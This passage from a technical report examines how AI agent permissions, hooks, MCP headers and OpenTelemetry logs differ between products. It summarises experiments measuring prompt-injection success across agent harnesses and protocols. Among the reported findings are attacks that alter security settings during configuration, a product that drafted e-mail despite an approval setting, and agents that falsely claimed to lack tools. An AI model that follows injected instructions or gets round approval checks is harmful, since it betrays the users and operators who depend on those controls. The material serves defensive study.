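A server can choose to copy further arguments into headers. The region in Körbächer's example travels in a header called `Mcp-Param-Region`. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) allows this for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values but not for items in a list, so it would fail for a mail tool that accepts a list of recipients. Load balancers, gateways and logging systems can also see headers. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced these argument headers advises against copying personal information into them, and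 an e-mail address is personal information. A server could add a separate argument for the recipient's domain and copy only that, but it would then have to check that the domain matches the actual address.

The gateway can instead read the body, as before. Every MCP tool call puts the tool's name and arguments in the same places, so one adapter can find the arguments of any call. But each server chooses its own field names within the arguments, so somebody still has to tell the adapter that the recipient is under `recipient` in one mail tool and `to` in another.

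Authorizing requests by their headers is safe only if the headers match the body. A server that reads the body must reject a request in which the two differ, but older versions of the protocol have no such rule. A gateway that enforces policy on header values should therefore check the protocol version and refuse older requests. The proposal, which is more cautious than the announcement, forbids gateways and servers to trust header values in security-sensitive decisions, because the values come from tool arguments that a model or a malicious client may have influenced. For example, if a header contains a customer number, the system must check the user's own permissions before releasing that customer's data. Refusing a call because of its tool name is safer, provided the server behind the gateway checks that the header matches the body.

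None of this applies to local servers, because they communicate over stdio, which has no HTTP headers. The maintainers want to run HTTP over stdio in future, which would give local and remote servers the same request format. But a call that never leaves the employee's computer would still not pass through the company's gateway.

### The end of protocol logging

MCP has had a feature called Logging, through which a server can send the client messages about its work. It was never suitable as an audit log. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a server must not send log messages unless the client asks for them with the request, and even then it only "may" send them. The messages must not contain personal identifying information, which would exclude Alice's address.

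The July 2026 revision deprecates the protocol's logging feature, with removal possible from July 2027. According to the proposal behind the change, established tools already do the job better, and the feature burdens every client and server for little value. "Nothing in-protocol replaces it," according to the notes for developers using the official Python kit. Local servers should write their logs to stderr, the standard channel for a program's diagnostic output. For structured records, the maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software, which has its own naming conventions for such records.

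The same revision does fix the field names for the common identifier that lets an auditor join separate records. A client that passes on tracing information puts it in the `_meta` field as `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. `traceparent` identifies the whole trace and the step that made the call. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal, the names had to be fixed because if some developers had added a prefix to `traceparent`, programs looking for the plain name would have missed it and the trace would have broken.

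The convention applies only when a developer chooses to use tracing, and the official software kits handle it differently. The Ruby kit passes the three fields through unchanged and leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. For the Python kit, Kludex (2026) proposed built-in tracing that would record each call, its tool and any error, but only once the operator sets up OpenTelemetry. Products that follow the specification can therefore keep anything from a full trace to none at all.

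An auditor of the e-mail to Alice would find the following:

| Question | What MCP offers | What someone has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the request? | An access token, if the server uses authorization | A record that links the token to a person and an agent |
| What did the model propose? | The tool name and arguments in the request | Storage of the arguments, with rules for personal data |
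| Which rule applied? | No standard field | The log of the framework, gateway or policy engine |
| What did the mail server do? | The tool's result | The mail service's own delivery record |

The trace fields can link these records, but they do not make them trustworthy, because the caller supplies the trace identifier. A faulty or compromised client can omit it or reuse an old one. The specification also does not set how long to keep records or how to stop an agent from altering them. Each company has to decide both, so an auditor cannot assume that two companies handle them the same way.

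### The dispute over who does the security work

Soon after the July revision was released, Nik Kale, who has spent two years building agent systems that use MCP, argued in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that it "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". Security teams could previously concentrate on the start of a session, but now have to inspect every request. Kale is especially worried about handles. They pass through the conversation, where text from outsiders may also end up, so someone who obtains a handle might use it like a password. Kale is also concerned about MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers supply small interactive pages that the AI application displays. Harmful code in such a page would run on the user's side, where network security tools may not see it.

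The maintainers made the change mainly for reliability and scale. They describe the sessionless design as one of the features developers requested most, because it lets ordinary web infrastructure spread requests over many copies of a server. In the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, they also argue that a model can reason about a handle it can see and pass it from one tool to another, which it could not do with state hidden in the connection. MCP Apps run in a restricted frame, and hosts can review the pages in advance. Any action a page starts goes through the same consent and audit path as a direct tool call.

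Körbächer agrees that work has moved, but thinks the people who run a company's shared infrastructure benefit because they now have state they can check, authorize and audit instead of a hidden session. The guide's solution to the handle problem is to check each handle against the caller's token on every call, so that the handle alone doesn't grant access. A server without authorization has no token to check, so its handles should be impossible to guess and should expire.

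Kale's warning therefore applies most clearly to servers without authorization and to those that skip the comparison. The title overstates the risk for a server that follows the guide. The article also lists checking audience-bound tokens as a consequence of the July revision, although that requirement was already a year old. The broader point about responsibility is sound, because the specification cannot make developers carry out the checks it describes. A company that wants portable controls therefore has to test each server's behaviour rather than infer it from the protocol version the server supports.

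### Who governs MCP

Anthropic created MCP and donated it in late 2025 to the newly formed Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, to keep the protocol's governance independent of any one vendor, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. A group of lead and core maintainers reviews written proposals and makes decisions about the specification. Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, if a lead maintainer leaves, the remaining ones appoint the successor.

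A change to the core specification can now become final only after the project's conformance suite includes a test for it. These tests give buyers some evidence of whether a software kit follows the specification, but not of whether a company has configured its servers well. The maintainers have promised to wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before removing it, so a control built on the current request format should not suddenly stop working.

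MCP can also gain new capabilities through extensions, which have their own version numbers and maintainers. Enterprise-Managed Authorization is one, and a common format for audit records could become another. Extensions let the maintainers test an idea without imposing it on everyone. But they are off by default, and a control that needs one works only where both client and server support it. If many controls depend on extensions, companies will again have to track which products support which extensions, even though all of the products support MCP.

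The maintainers' Model Context Protocol roadmap of March 2026 listed audit trails, company logins, gateway behaviour and portable configuration as predictable problems for enterprises, and described this work as the least defined of its four priorities. Enterprise-Managed Authorization has since dealt with the logins, and the new headers have dealt with part of the gateway problem. The November roadmap gives priority to agent identity and delegation but lists no deliverable for audit records or a shared policy format. Proposals for the March 2027 release must be final two and a half months beforehand, so any audit standard that is not already well advanced will have to wait until at least September 2027.

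## How permission rules, hooks and log formats differ between products

MCP leaves the agent's loop and most of the security policy to the host application. Whether an administrator can apply the e-mail rule in several products therefore depends on the features each one offers, starting with a hook that runs before the message is sent. If products offer the same feature under different names, a small program can translate between them, but it cannot add a feature that a product lacks.

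### Hooks in five frameworks

LangChain, CrewAI, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework are libraries for building agents. By the end of 2025, each let a developer's own code run just before a tool call and block it. The table shows their interfaces at that time. All five change quickly, so later releases may differ.

| Framework | Hook before a tool call | Can it stop the call? | What it can see |
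|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | `wrap_tool_call` middleware | Yes, by returning a message instead of running the tool | Tool, arguments, the agent's state with its messages |
| CrewAI | `before_tool_call` | Yes, by returning `False` | Tool, arguments, agent, task |
| Google ADK | `before_tool_callback` | Yes, by returning a substitute result | Tool, arguments, session state |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool input guardrail | Yes, but only for function tools | Tool, arguments, run context |
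| OpenAI Agents SDK | `on_tool_start` | No, it is for observing | Tool, run context |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Function middleware | Yes, by not passing the call on | Function, arguments |

The plain e-mail rule needs only the tool's name and the recipient, and every framework in the table passes both to a hook that can refuse the call. The frameworks differ in how the code expresses a refusal, which an adapter can handle, and in what the model receives afterwards. Google ADK, for example, returns a substitute result to the model as if the tool had produced it, so the wording of that result may influence whether the agent gives up or looks for another route.

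A product that "supports hooks" can use them to enforce a rule only if they can block an action. LangChain, CrewAI and the OpenAI SDK also have callbacks or event listeners meant for observation. These suit logging, but if an administrator attached the e-mail rule to one, it would record the forbidden message without preventing it.

The stricter rule, which forbids outside e-mail once the agent has read a confidential file, also requires a record of earlier results. All five frameworks can also run code after a tool call, and that code can record when the agent opens such a file. LangChain and Google ADK have a shared state for storing this record, and the OpenAI SDK passes a context object through the run. In other frameworks, the developer may have to store the record separately. Whoever installs the rule must also make sure the record reaches any sub-agent that can send e-mail.

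These hooks do not cover tools that run on a provider's own servers. The OpenAI guardrail, for example, does not apply to OpenAI's web search, and no adapter can add that coverage.

A hook in a library also runs only in the agents whose developers install it. An employer whose teams have built twenty agents with LangChain has to get the hook into all twenty programs. Customers of finished products, by contrast, can use only the settings and hooks that the maker provides.

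### How users tell agents what they may do

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions and compares them with five commercial agents. Eight of the proposals had passed peer review, twelve were preprints, and one was an open-source system without a paper. The survey classifies each system by how the user specifies a rule, how the system derives an internal rule from it, and how the system enforces that internal rule. Some systems fall into several categories, so the numbers in a row can add up to more than 21.

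| Stage | Approaches, with the number of systems |
|---|---|
| User's specification | Natural language (6), a choice from fixed options (5), nothing at all (5), security labels (3), structured rules (2), arbitrary code (1) |
| Derivation of the internal rule | The user's rule exactly as given (9), a model's prediction from the request or context (7), a model's translation of the user's text (4), a fixed translation (2), none (1) |
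| Enforcement | Software without AI (12), a model that judges compliance (3), code that a model writes for each request (3), the user's decision at the time (3), code that a model writes in advance from the policy (1), the tool's maker (1), none (1) |

Eleven proposals write their rules in formal systems, which differ not only in file format but also in which rules they can express. One uses temporal logic, which can describe the order of events and so could state the stricter e-mail rule. A list of tools marked "allow" or "deny" cannot express that rule, so the rule cannot be converted to that format. Natural-language rules are the easiest to copy between products, but two models may interpret "don't e-mail outsiders" differently, for example because only one of them treats contractors as outsiders.

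Michael and Roesner identify three aims in this literature: little work for the user, formally grounded rules, and deterministic enforcement, which gives the same answer every time. None of the 21 systems fully achieves all three. None has a proof that its enforcement code is correct, though Michael and Roesner argue that one would be worthwhile because such code is a small part of any agent. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, two of them only between sessions. Six of the 21 define no threat model, so a reader cannot tell which attacks they are meant to withstand.

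The commercial comparison covered Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. In May and June 2026, the researchers set up each agent in a clean environment, granted it a few permissions and gave it tasks under each available setting. For instance, the chatbots drafted and sent e-mail from a test Gmail account. The researchers could not see the source code of any of the five agents, so they could describe the agents' behaviour but not their internal rules.

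Four of the agents let users choose from fixed options and relied at least partly on asking them. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action its permissions covered, and users could not approve actions in advance. That restriction did not carry over to the same product's agent mode, which controls a remote browser. Agent mode had no permission settings and opened Gmail in that browser without the approval that chat mode required.

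Claude let users mark each permission "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an e-mail draft without asking, and the logged MCP request contained `approvalRequired: false`. The authors reproduced this on at least three occasions and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026. They attribute it to an automatic reviewer that users could turn off only by withdrawing the tool. An administrator who translated another product's "ask first" rule into Claude's setting would therefore not have got the same enforcement, even though the wording matched.

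Commercial agents did better than the proposals at letting users revise permissions, except for Claude Cowork. Its old sessions kept their access to a folder, and the authors found no way to revoke it within the app. They object more to the fact that users often have to choose between constant approval requests and an AI reviewer they can barely control. These products change fast and their AI reviewers may behave inconsistently, so the individual findings may already be out of date. They still show why an administrator has to test what a setting does.

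### One restriction in two rule formats

Suppose the employer provides a mail server called `mail` over MCP and wants to stop two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, from using its `send_email` tool. In the formats that the products used at the end of 2025, the rule for Claude Code goes into a JSON settings file:

```json
{"permissions": {"deny": ["mcp__mail__send_email"]}}
```

For Codex, it goes into the server's entry in a TOML configuration file:

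```toml
[mcp_servers.mail]
disabled_tools = ["send_email"]
```

A script could convert one rule into the other by changing how the tool is identified. Claude Code joins the server and tool names with underscores, while Codex lists the tool under its server. But both rules also block the message to Alice, because neither list accepts a condition on the recipient. To allow that message, the employer again needs code that reads the arguments.

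If the employer later allows employees to send e-mail but requires them to confirm each message, the entry in Claude Code would be changed from `deny` to `ask`. The Codex list had no equivalent of `ask`, and its approval policy applied to the whole session. The converted rule would therefore have to disable the tool, which is stricter than the original, or change when Codex prompts for approval of other actions too, which is broader.

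Michael and Roesner found a similar difference in mid-2026. Codex's automatic review was off by default, and users could turn it on or off at any time, but only for all tools in the session at once. A user could not use this setting to have file reads reviewed automatically while deciding on each e-mail personally. The maker would have to add a setting for individual tools, or the employer would have to enforce the distinction outside Codex.

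### What OpenTelemetry records about a tool call

Logs have come closer to a common format than permissions have. MCP's maintainers recommend OpenTelemetry in place of the protocol's deprecated Logging feature. OpenTelemetry stores each operation as a span, a timed record with named fields and a link to the operation that started it. Its semantic conventions specify the field names, so that a monitoring program can find the same information in spans from different frameworks.

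With invented identifiers, and with some fields left out, the e-mail to Alice would produce two spans like these:

```text
invoke_agent office-assistant
    gen_ai.agent.id               asst_12
    gen_ai.agent.version          1.0.0
    gen_ai.conversation.id        conv_88

    execute_tool send_email
        gen_ai.tool.name            send_email
        gen_ai.tool.call.id         call_7
        gen_ai.tool.call.arguments  (opt-in)
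        gen_ai.tool.call.result     (opt-in)
```

The outer span describes the agent's run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires a framework to fill in the agent's identifier, version and conversation only where these apply or are available. The inner span describes the tool call and includes an `error.type` field if the call fails.

The log leaves out the arguments and the result unless somebody turns them on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that both may contain sensitive information. It applies the same default to the model's instructions, inputs and outputs, citing storage costs, regulation and the need to restrict who can read user data. These are good reasons, but the default removes what an auditor of the e-mail rule needs. A message to Alice and a message to a stranger would leave the same kind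 of record, with different times and call identifiers but no recipient.

For production systems that handle sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. They do not yet define a common format for that reference. An application can also run a hook that edits messages before OpenTelemetry records them. This is useful for removing personal data, but it means an auditor cannot assume the stored text is what the model received.

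Coverage is also uneven. Under the conventions, instrumentation (the code that produces the spans) should record tool calls wherever it can. Applications often run tools with their own code, so the project encourages developers to add spans by hand for any calls the automatic instrumentation misses. If they do not, the trace omits those calls but still looks complete.

A larger omission, noted by the web-agent company TinyFish, is that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act or under what constraints. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the agent, the model, the tool and even an evaluation score, but none for a permission decision, the rule behind it or the person who approved the call. A company can add its own fields, but other companies' products will not fill them in until the project or the vendors agree on names.

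### A shared vocabulary that is still changing

OpenTelemetry gives its conventions for generative AI the status "Development", and its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* describes a stable version as still to come. Secondary reports can be confusing on this point because the conventions have moved to a separate repository. OpenTelemetry created that repository on 5 May 2026 (OpenTelemetry, 2026) and no longer maintains the old page, according to its *Moved* notice. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June. On 21 August, the new repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release.

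The status matters because the names change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in each of the five releases from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.41 split the agent span into one form for remote agents and another for agents inside the same program.

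Instrumentation built on version 1.36 or earlier of OpenTelemetry's conventions is supposed to keep producing its old format by default, so that existing monitoring doesn't break, and operators have to select the latest version in a setting. Two products can therefore both support OpenTelemetry but use different field names. A search for `gen_ai.provider.name` would miss every record from a product still using the old format. A translation table could fix this, and could also match up the token count fields, which have been renamed too.

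Vendors are adopting the format anyway. In October 2026, Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude Platform in public beta (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). Developers can send traces from Anthropic's model interface, managed agents and software kits to their existing monitoring tools.

Someone still has to connect each framework to the shared conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this involves finding suitable extension points, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the output and maintaining the connection as the framework changes. The project says each new framework takes substantial engineering time. It has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with a program called Weaver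 checking the resulting records and engineers reviewing the plan and the code. If that succeeds, differences in naming will take less work to bridge, but the agents will still need the framework to have a suitable extension point.

### What two surveys find in agent logs and traces

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It finds that logs usually record operational details such as inputs, outputs and timing, but record permissions much less consistently. Of the 16 logging approaches it compares, it describes three that record permissions. One of these uses a shared gateway to link each action to the authority that an agent received from another agent or a user. The paper attributes the difference to ease of observation, since software can capture a tool call as it happens, whereas a permission has to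 be explicitly attached to the action.

Researchers who want to analyse logs from several sources generally write an adapter for each one. The survey describes four systems that use predefined mappings or parsers to convert records into a common form, and each needs an extension when a new format appears. HarnessAudit's common trace format also addresses this problem. A fifth system in the survey, FOAP, uses a language model to normalise records while the agent runs. It handles changing formats better, but in tests of the prototype its success rate could fall as events became more varied, and complex events took longer to process.

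Even a successful conversion may not make the records comparable. In their log survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish structural uniformity, where records have the same fields, from semantic equivalence, where the fields mean the same thing. For example, one mail tool might report "success" when it has placed a message in a queue, and another only when the recipient's server has accepted it. A converter could put both reports in the same field, and an auditor would then count some undelivered messages as sent. To prevent that, whoever writes the converter has to know how each tool behaves.

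Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, examined 71 works on tracing what an agent did and what evidence it relied on. They list a unified trace schema among the open challenges. Such a schema would need to record events and the relations between them, because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. If an agent e-mails a stranger after reading a message containing an instruction to do so, an ordered log shows both events, but the auditor has to infer the connection.

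The trace survey also found little reporting of tamper-evident traces, which would reveal later changes. A shared format doesn't solve this problem, since an agent or an intruder can alter a correctly formatted log. The finding deserves some caution because the survey selected works by following citations from 15 starting points and had no independent second reviewer. It also notes that unrefereed preprints are concentrated in areas such as runtime enforcement and observability, where it finds the sharpest gaps.

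### Differences a translator can and cannot fix

The differences between products call for different remedies:

| Difference | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `gen_ai.system` in older logs, `gen_ai.provider.name` in newer ones | A translation table, updated as releases change |
| Form of a refusal | `False` in CrewAI, a substitute result in Google ADK | An adapter for each framework |
| Meaning | "Success" for a queued message or for a delivered one | A mapping by someone who knows both tools, then a test |
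| Missing field | No recipient in the log, or no record of the approver | The product or another component has to record it |
| Missing setting | No separate automatic review for each tool in Codex | A change by the maker, or enforcement elsewhere |
| Missing hook | A tool that runs on the provider's servers | A change by the provider, or withdrawal of the tool |

A translator can use only the information it receives. If a product writes identical records for an e-mail to Alice and an e-mail to a stranger, no program that reads only those records can distinguish the two e-mails. Similarly, if a framework reports a call only after running it, an adapter can reformat the report but cannot block the call. Some systems reconstruct missing information, such as Watson, a system in the log survey that infers an agent's possible reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Such inferences may help a developer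 find a bug, but an auditor should not treat an inferred approval as evidence that somebody gave one.

Another component can sometimes supply what the framework lacks. A gateway can store the recipient of every e-mail that passes through it, even if the framework's log omits the arguments. AgentSight, another system in the log survey by Wang and colleagues, observes traffic with the model and effects on the computer from outside the application, so it needs no hook in the framework. Wang and colleagues caution that such external records usually contain less information about the agent's task, so somebody has to match them to the right agent and step. Only a few of the approaches they reviewed combine external records with the framework's.

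For the plain e-mail rule, an adapter can handle most of the differences between the five libraries, as long as the application itself runs the mail tool. Finished products and tools on a provider's servers are harder, because the customer may be unable to add a check or a field. A common rule format would help there only if the maker also provided a place to enforce the rule.

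## Experiments that keep the model and change the framework or protocol

A product's documentation can show that it has a hook or a setting, but not how safely a model behaves inside it. To measure that, researchers run one model in several frameworks with the same tasks and attacks, then compare the results. In the e-mail example, such an experiment would measure the model's behaviour by recording how often it e-mails a stranger when nothing stops it. An enforced rule is a check outside the model that blocks a forbidden call even when the model attempts it. Most of the experiments so far measure behaviour, but they are easily mistaken for evidence about enforced rules.

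### 130 tests on AutoGen and CrewAI

Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built the same university information system twice, once with Microsoft's AutoGen and once with CrewAI. Both versions had a coordinating agent and specialists for jobs such as academic advising and student finance. The agents could query a database of invented student records, search the web and run code in a container. Nguyen and Husain ran 13 scenarios on each framework with each of five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Nova Pro), for a total of 130 tests. The agents refused in 34 of 65 tests (52.3%) on AutoGen and 20 of 65 (30.8%) on CrewAI.

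The gap is 21.5 percentage points. If all 130 tests were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be

0.215 ± 1.96 × √(0.523 × 0.477 / 65 + 0.308 × 0.692 / 65) = 0.215 ± 0.165

or roughly 5 to 38 points. But the tests were not independent, because every model faced the same 13 scenarios on both frameworks. The published results allow each AutoGen test to be matched with its CrewAI twin. In 51 of the 65 pairs the outcome was the same, and in the other 14 only the AutoGen version refused. No model refused a scenario on CrewAI that it had gone along with on AutoGen. Matching the tests narrows the interval to about 12 to 32 points.

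That is too optimistic, though, because tests of the same model also tend to have similar results. Grok 2 accounts for 6 of the 14 differences, and without it the gap falls to 15 points. Treating the five models as the sample, with gaps of 8, 8, 15, 31 and 46 points, widens the interval to about 1 to 42 points. So AutoGen probably did produce more refusals in this particular system, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

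It is also unclear how many of the refusals were good ones. One of the 13 scenarios was a legitimate request for a student's data that the agents should have granted. Leaving it out barely changes the result (51.7% against 30.0%), but Nguyen and Husain also counted an agent as having rejected an attack if it got stuck or claimed to lack a tool that it had. AutoGen lets agents hand a conversation to one another, and some Nova Pro runs got stuck in loops. An agent that fails to carry out an attack for such reasons might also fail at legitimate tasks. Simple legitimate queries worked in both versions, but they are a weak test of whether harder tasks would.

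Nguyen and Husain think the architecture explains the gap. In AutoGen, an agent that takes over a conversation receives its whole history, so it may recognise a suspicious request. In CrewAI, a coordinator assigns specialists subtasks that it may have reworded. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary these features separately, for example by giving CrewAI's specialists the full history. They also cite earlier work by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which ran one design on both frameworks and attributed most weaknesses to loose instructions, insecure tools and unprotected code execution. The models are also several generations old.

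### One model in several harnesses

The experiments of 2026 are larger and use newer models. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, wrote 128 cases in which an agent receives a legitimate task and meets an attacker's instruction in some material it has to handle. They used three harnesses: OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers, and two similar systems, Nanobot and Hermes. Four models ran on all three, with three runs of each case. The attack success rates were:

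| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often on OpenClaw as on Nanobot. The model completed 92.9% of legitimate tasks on Nanobot and 95.3% on OpenClaw, so a general failure to complete tasks on Nanobot does not explain the gap. The framework also changes which model looks safest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were equally vulnerable on OpenClaw, but on Hermes attacks succeeded almost three times as often against DeepSeek-V4-Pro as against GLM-5.2.

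A language model, GPT-5.4, judged the outcomes. On a sample of 360 runs, its verdicts on whether attacks succeeded matched automatic checks 89.7% of the time. Errors at that rate could create or hide a gap of a few points, but they are unlikely to explain a 42-point gap.

On all three harnesses, the most successful attacks came while the agent was setting up or changing its own configuration. They often altered a security setting during work the user had authorised. This matters for a policy file meant to be used across products, because the agent may be asked to install it.

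Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, found a much smaller difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their 120 cases placed hostile text in an e-mail, a web page or a skill file (a set of working instructions for the agent). Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases on OpenClaw, 48.6% on Nanobot and 45.8% on NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed version of OpenClaw. Chance could account for the 8.6-point gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot. Even if all 120 cases ran on each framework, the interval for that gap would be about −4 to 21 points, on the same simple assumption of independence. The comparison is even less certain because the percentages for Nanobot and NemoClaw cannot come from 120 cases, though they do fit 72 (35 and 33 successes).

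Nanobot did worse than OpenClaw in that experiment, but in HarnessRisk all four models did better on Nanobot. The two experiments used different models, cases and software versions, any of which could explain the conflicting results. Whatever the cause, it would be a mistake to rate a framework's safety on its own and expect the rating to hold for every model.

The broadest comparison, *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October. It tested 11 models in five coding harnesses, covering 51 of the 55 possible pairings. Because an incompetent agent can look safe, the benchmark pairs each of 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin and counts the risky task only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts. Software then examines files, records and received data to determine whether harm occurred. A task counts as a successful attack if at least one of its four runs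 is harmful, so the percentages are higher than the risk in a single run.

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | not run | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | not run | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |

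GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of the eligible tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, and on 77.0% in Codex, although it completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both. This gap is an outlier. For each of the other ten models, the best and worst harnesses differed by 6 to 15 percentage points. Most pairings had about 200 eligible tasks, so an 8-point gap between two harnesses could be due to chance if the tasks are independent. The choice of model usually mattered far more than the choice of harness. In Claude Code, for instance, harm rates ranged from 20.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 95.5% for the small Qwen3.5-4B.

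A model's overall harm rate can hide some of the effect of a harness, because the model may cause harm on different tasks in different products. Feng and colleagues compared outcomes task by task and found that these shifts were greater among the stronger models. The weaker models caused harm on most tasks wherever they ran. A company that switches harness might therefore see the same harm rate and still face new failures.

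### Adding a framework to a bare model

Other researchers test the model on its own, then measure what changes when they add a framework. This comparison is useful because developers often publish safety results for the bare model, while their customers use it inside an agent.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models, each on its own and in five harnesses built for scientific research. Each setup received 50 harmful chemistry requests in plain form, in two kinds of rewording and through an attack that adapts to the model's answers. Harmful compliance was higher with the harness than without it in 54 of the 80 comparisons, the same in 11 and lower in 15.

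Many of these changes were small, and a single request accounts for two percentage points. With plain requests, compliance rose in 10 of 20 comparisons and fell by one request in four. But some rises were very large. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of plain requests on its own and 72% in a harness called DrugAgent. None of the five harnesses raised the newer GPT-6-Luna's compliance with plain requests. The adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 on its own and on 38% to 60% when the model was in a harness. Against GPT-5.2 on its own, the attack succeeded on 56% of requests, and the effect of the harnesses ranged from a 20-point drop to a 20-point rise.

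Lee and colleagues do not know which part of a harness is responsible. Its instructions, extra context, repeated model calls and tools could all contribute. For the three simpler ways of asking, the team counted a request as successful if any of three answers was harmful, but it ran the adaptive attack only once because of its cost. The study also concerns what an agent will tell its user. A permission rule for tool calls would not stop a harmful answer written as ordinary text, so an operator would also need a monitor that reads the answers.

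The effect can look quite different with milder tests. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, first published in March and revised in October, compared six models used directly with the same models in three scaffolds, or simple arrangements of model calls:

- ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- A multi-agent version has a second call criticise the answer, after which the model may revise it.
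- Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has separate calls answer them, and combines the results.

The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, agreeing with a user to please them, and refusing the right requests. Across 60,112 scored answers, the models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when used directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences from direct use are within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. With map-reduce, the rate fell to 68.6%, a loss of 7.3 points (interval 6.4 to 8.1).

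Much of that loss may come from how the tests worked. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it divided a question, so the separate calls answered an open question and only the final call had the options. To find out how much this could matter, Gringras gave five models 220 matched questions in both forms. On questions about pleasing the user, 33.7% of answers were safe with options and 53.3% without. On questions about social bias, the figures were 94.3% and 99.2%. The two forms also needed different scoring methods, so these gaps do not show that a model's underlying disposition changed. But they are as large as many of the differences that other researchers attribute to frameworks.

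The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On the same questions about pleasing the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An organisation therefore could not correct for the framework by adjusting every model's score by the same amount.

The study provides less evidence about agents that act. The ReAct version had only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and used a tool in about a quarter of the runs with detailed records. The main experiment included no production frameworks. When Gringras tested some separately, an error in the scoring program produced a false gap of 48 points on a test of factual recall, large enough to have been the main result of most other studies here. Only reading the raw answers revealed the error.

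### Function calling compared with MCP

If products converge on MCP, it matters whether the protocol makes agents easier or harder to attack. In *Bridging AI and Software Security* (July 2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues compared MCP with function calling. They ran 3,250 attack scenarios on agents with financial and healthcare tools, using seven models. Some attacks targeted the model's reasoning, for instance through prompt injection, and others targeted the surrounding software by tampering with the structured data that describes or requests a tool.

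| Target of the attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 59% | 68.3% |
| The surrounding software | 88.0% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.6% |

MCP came out ahead overall but behind on attacks against the model's reasoning. The overall figures are very close to the plain average of the two rows above them, so they depend on giving both kinds of attack equal weight. If w is the share of attacks aimed at the model's reasoning, the two protocols come out level when

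59w + 88(1 − w) = 68.3w + 57(1 − w)

which gives w ≈ 0.77. An organisation that expects more than about three quarters of its attacks to arrive as misleading text would do worse with MCP on these numbers. For an office agent that reads e-mail from strangers all day, that is quite possible.

Gasmi and colleagues attribute the difference to where the tools run. Their function-calling agents kept the tool definitions and the code that ran the tools together, so tampering with one could affect the other. With MCP, the tools ran on a separate server that an attacker had to compromise first. But MCP also passed more material to the model, which gave attackers more chances to mislead it. The most complex multi-step attacks succeeded 91% to 96% of the time with either protocol.

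The comparison has several weaknesses. An MCP host still uses function calling to communicate with its model, so the experiment compares two complete set-ups rather than two interchangeable protocols. The agents ran in their default configurations, without the extra protection a careful company might add. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of success rates for the simplest attacks, which is a reason not to rely heavily on a gap of 11 points. The rate for MCP is higher than for function calling in one set (60% against 56%) but lower in the other (38.7% against 45.3%).

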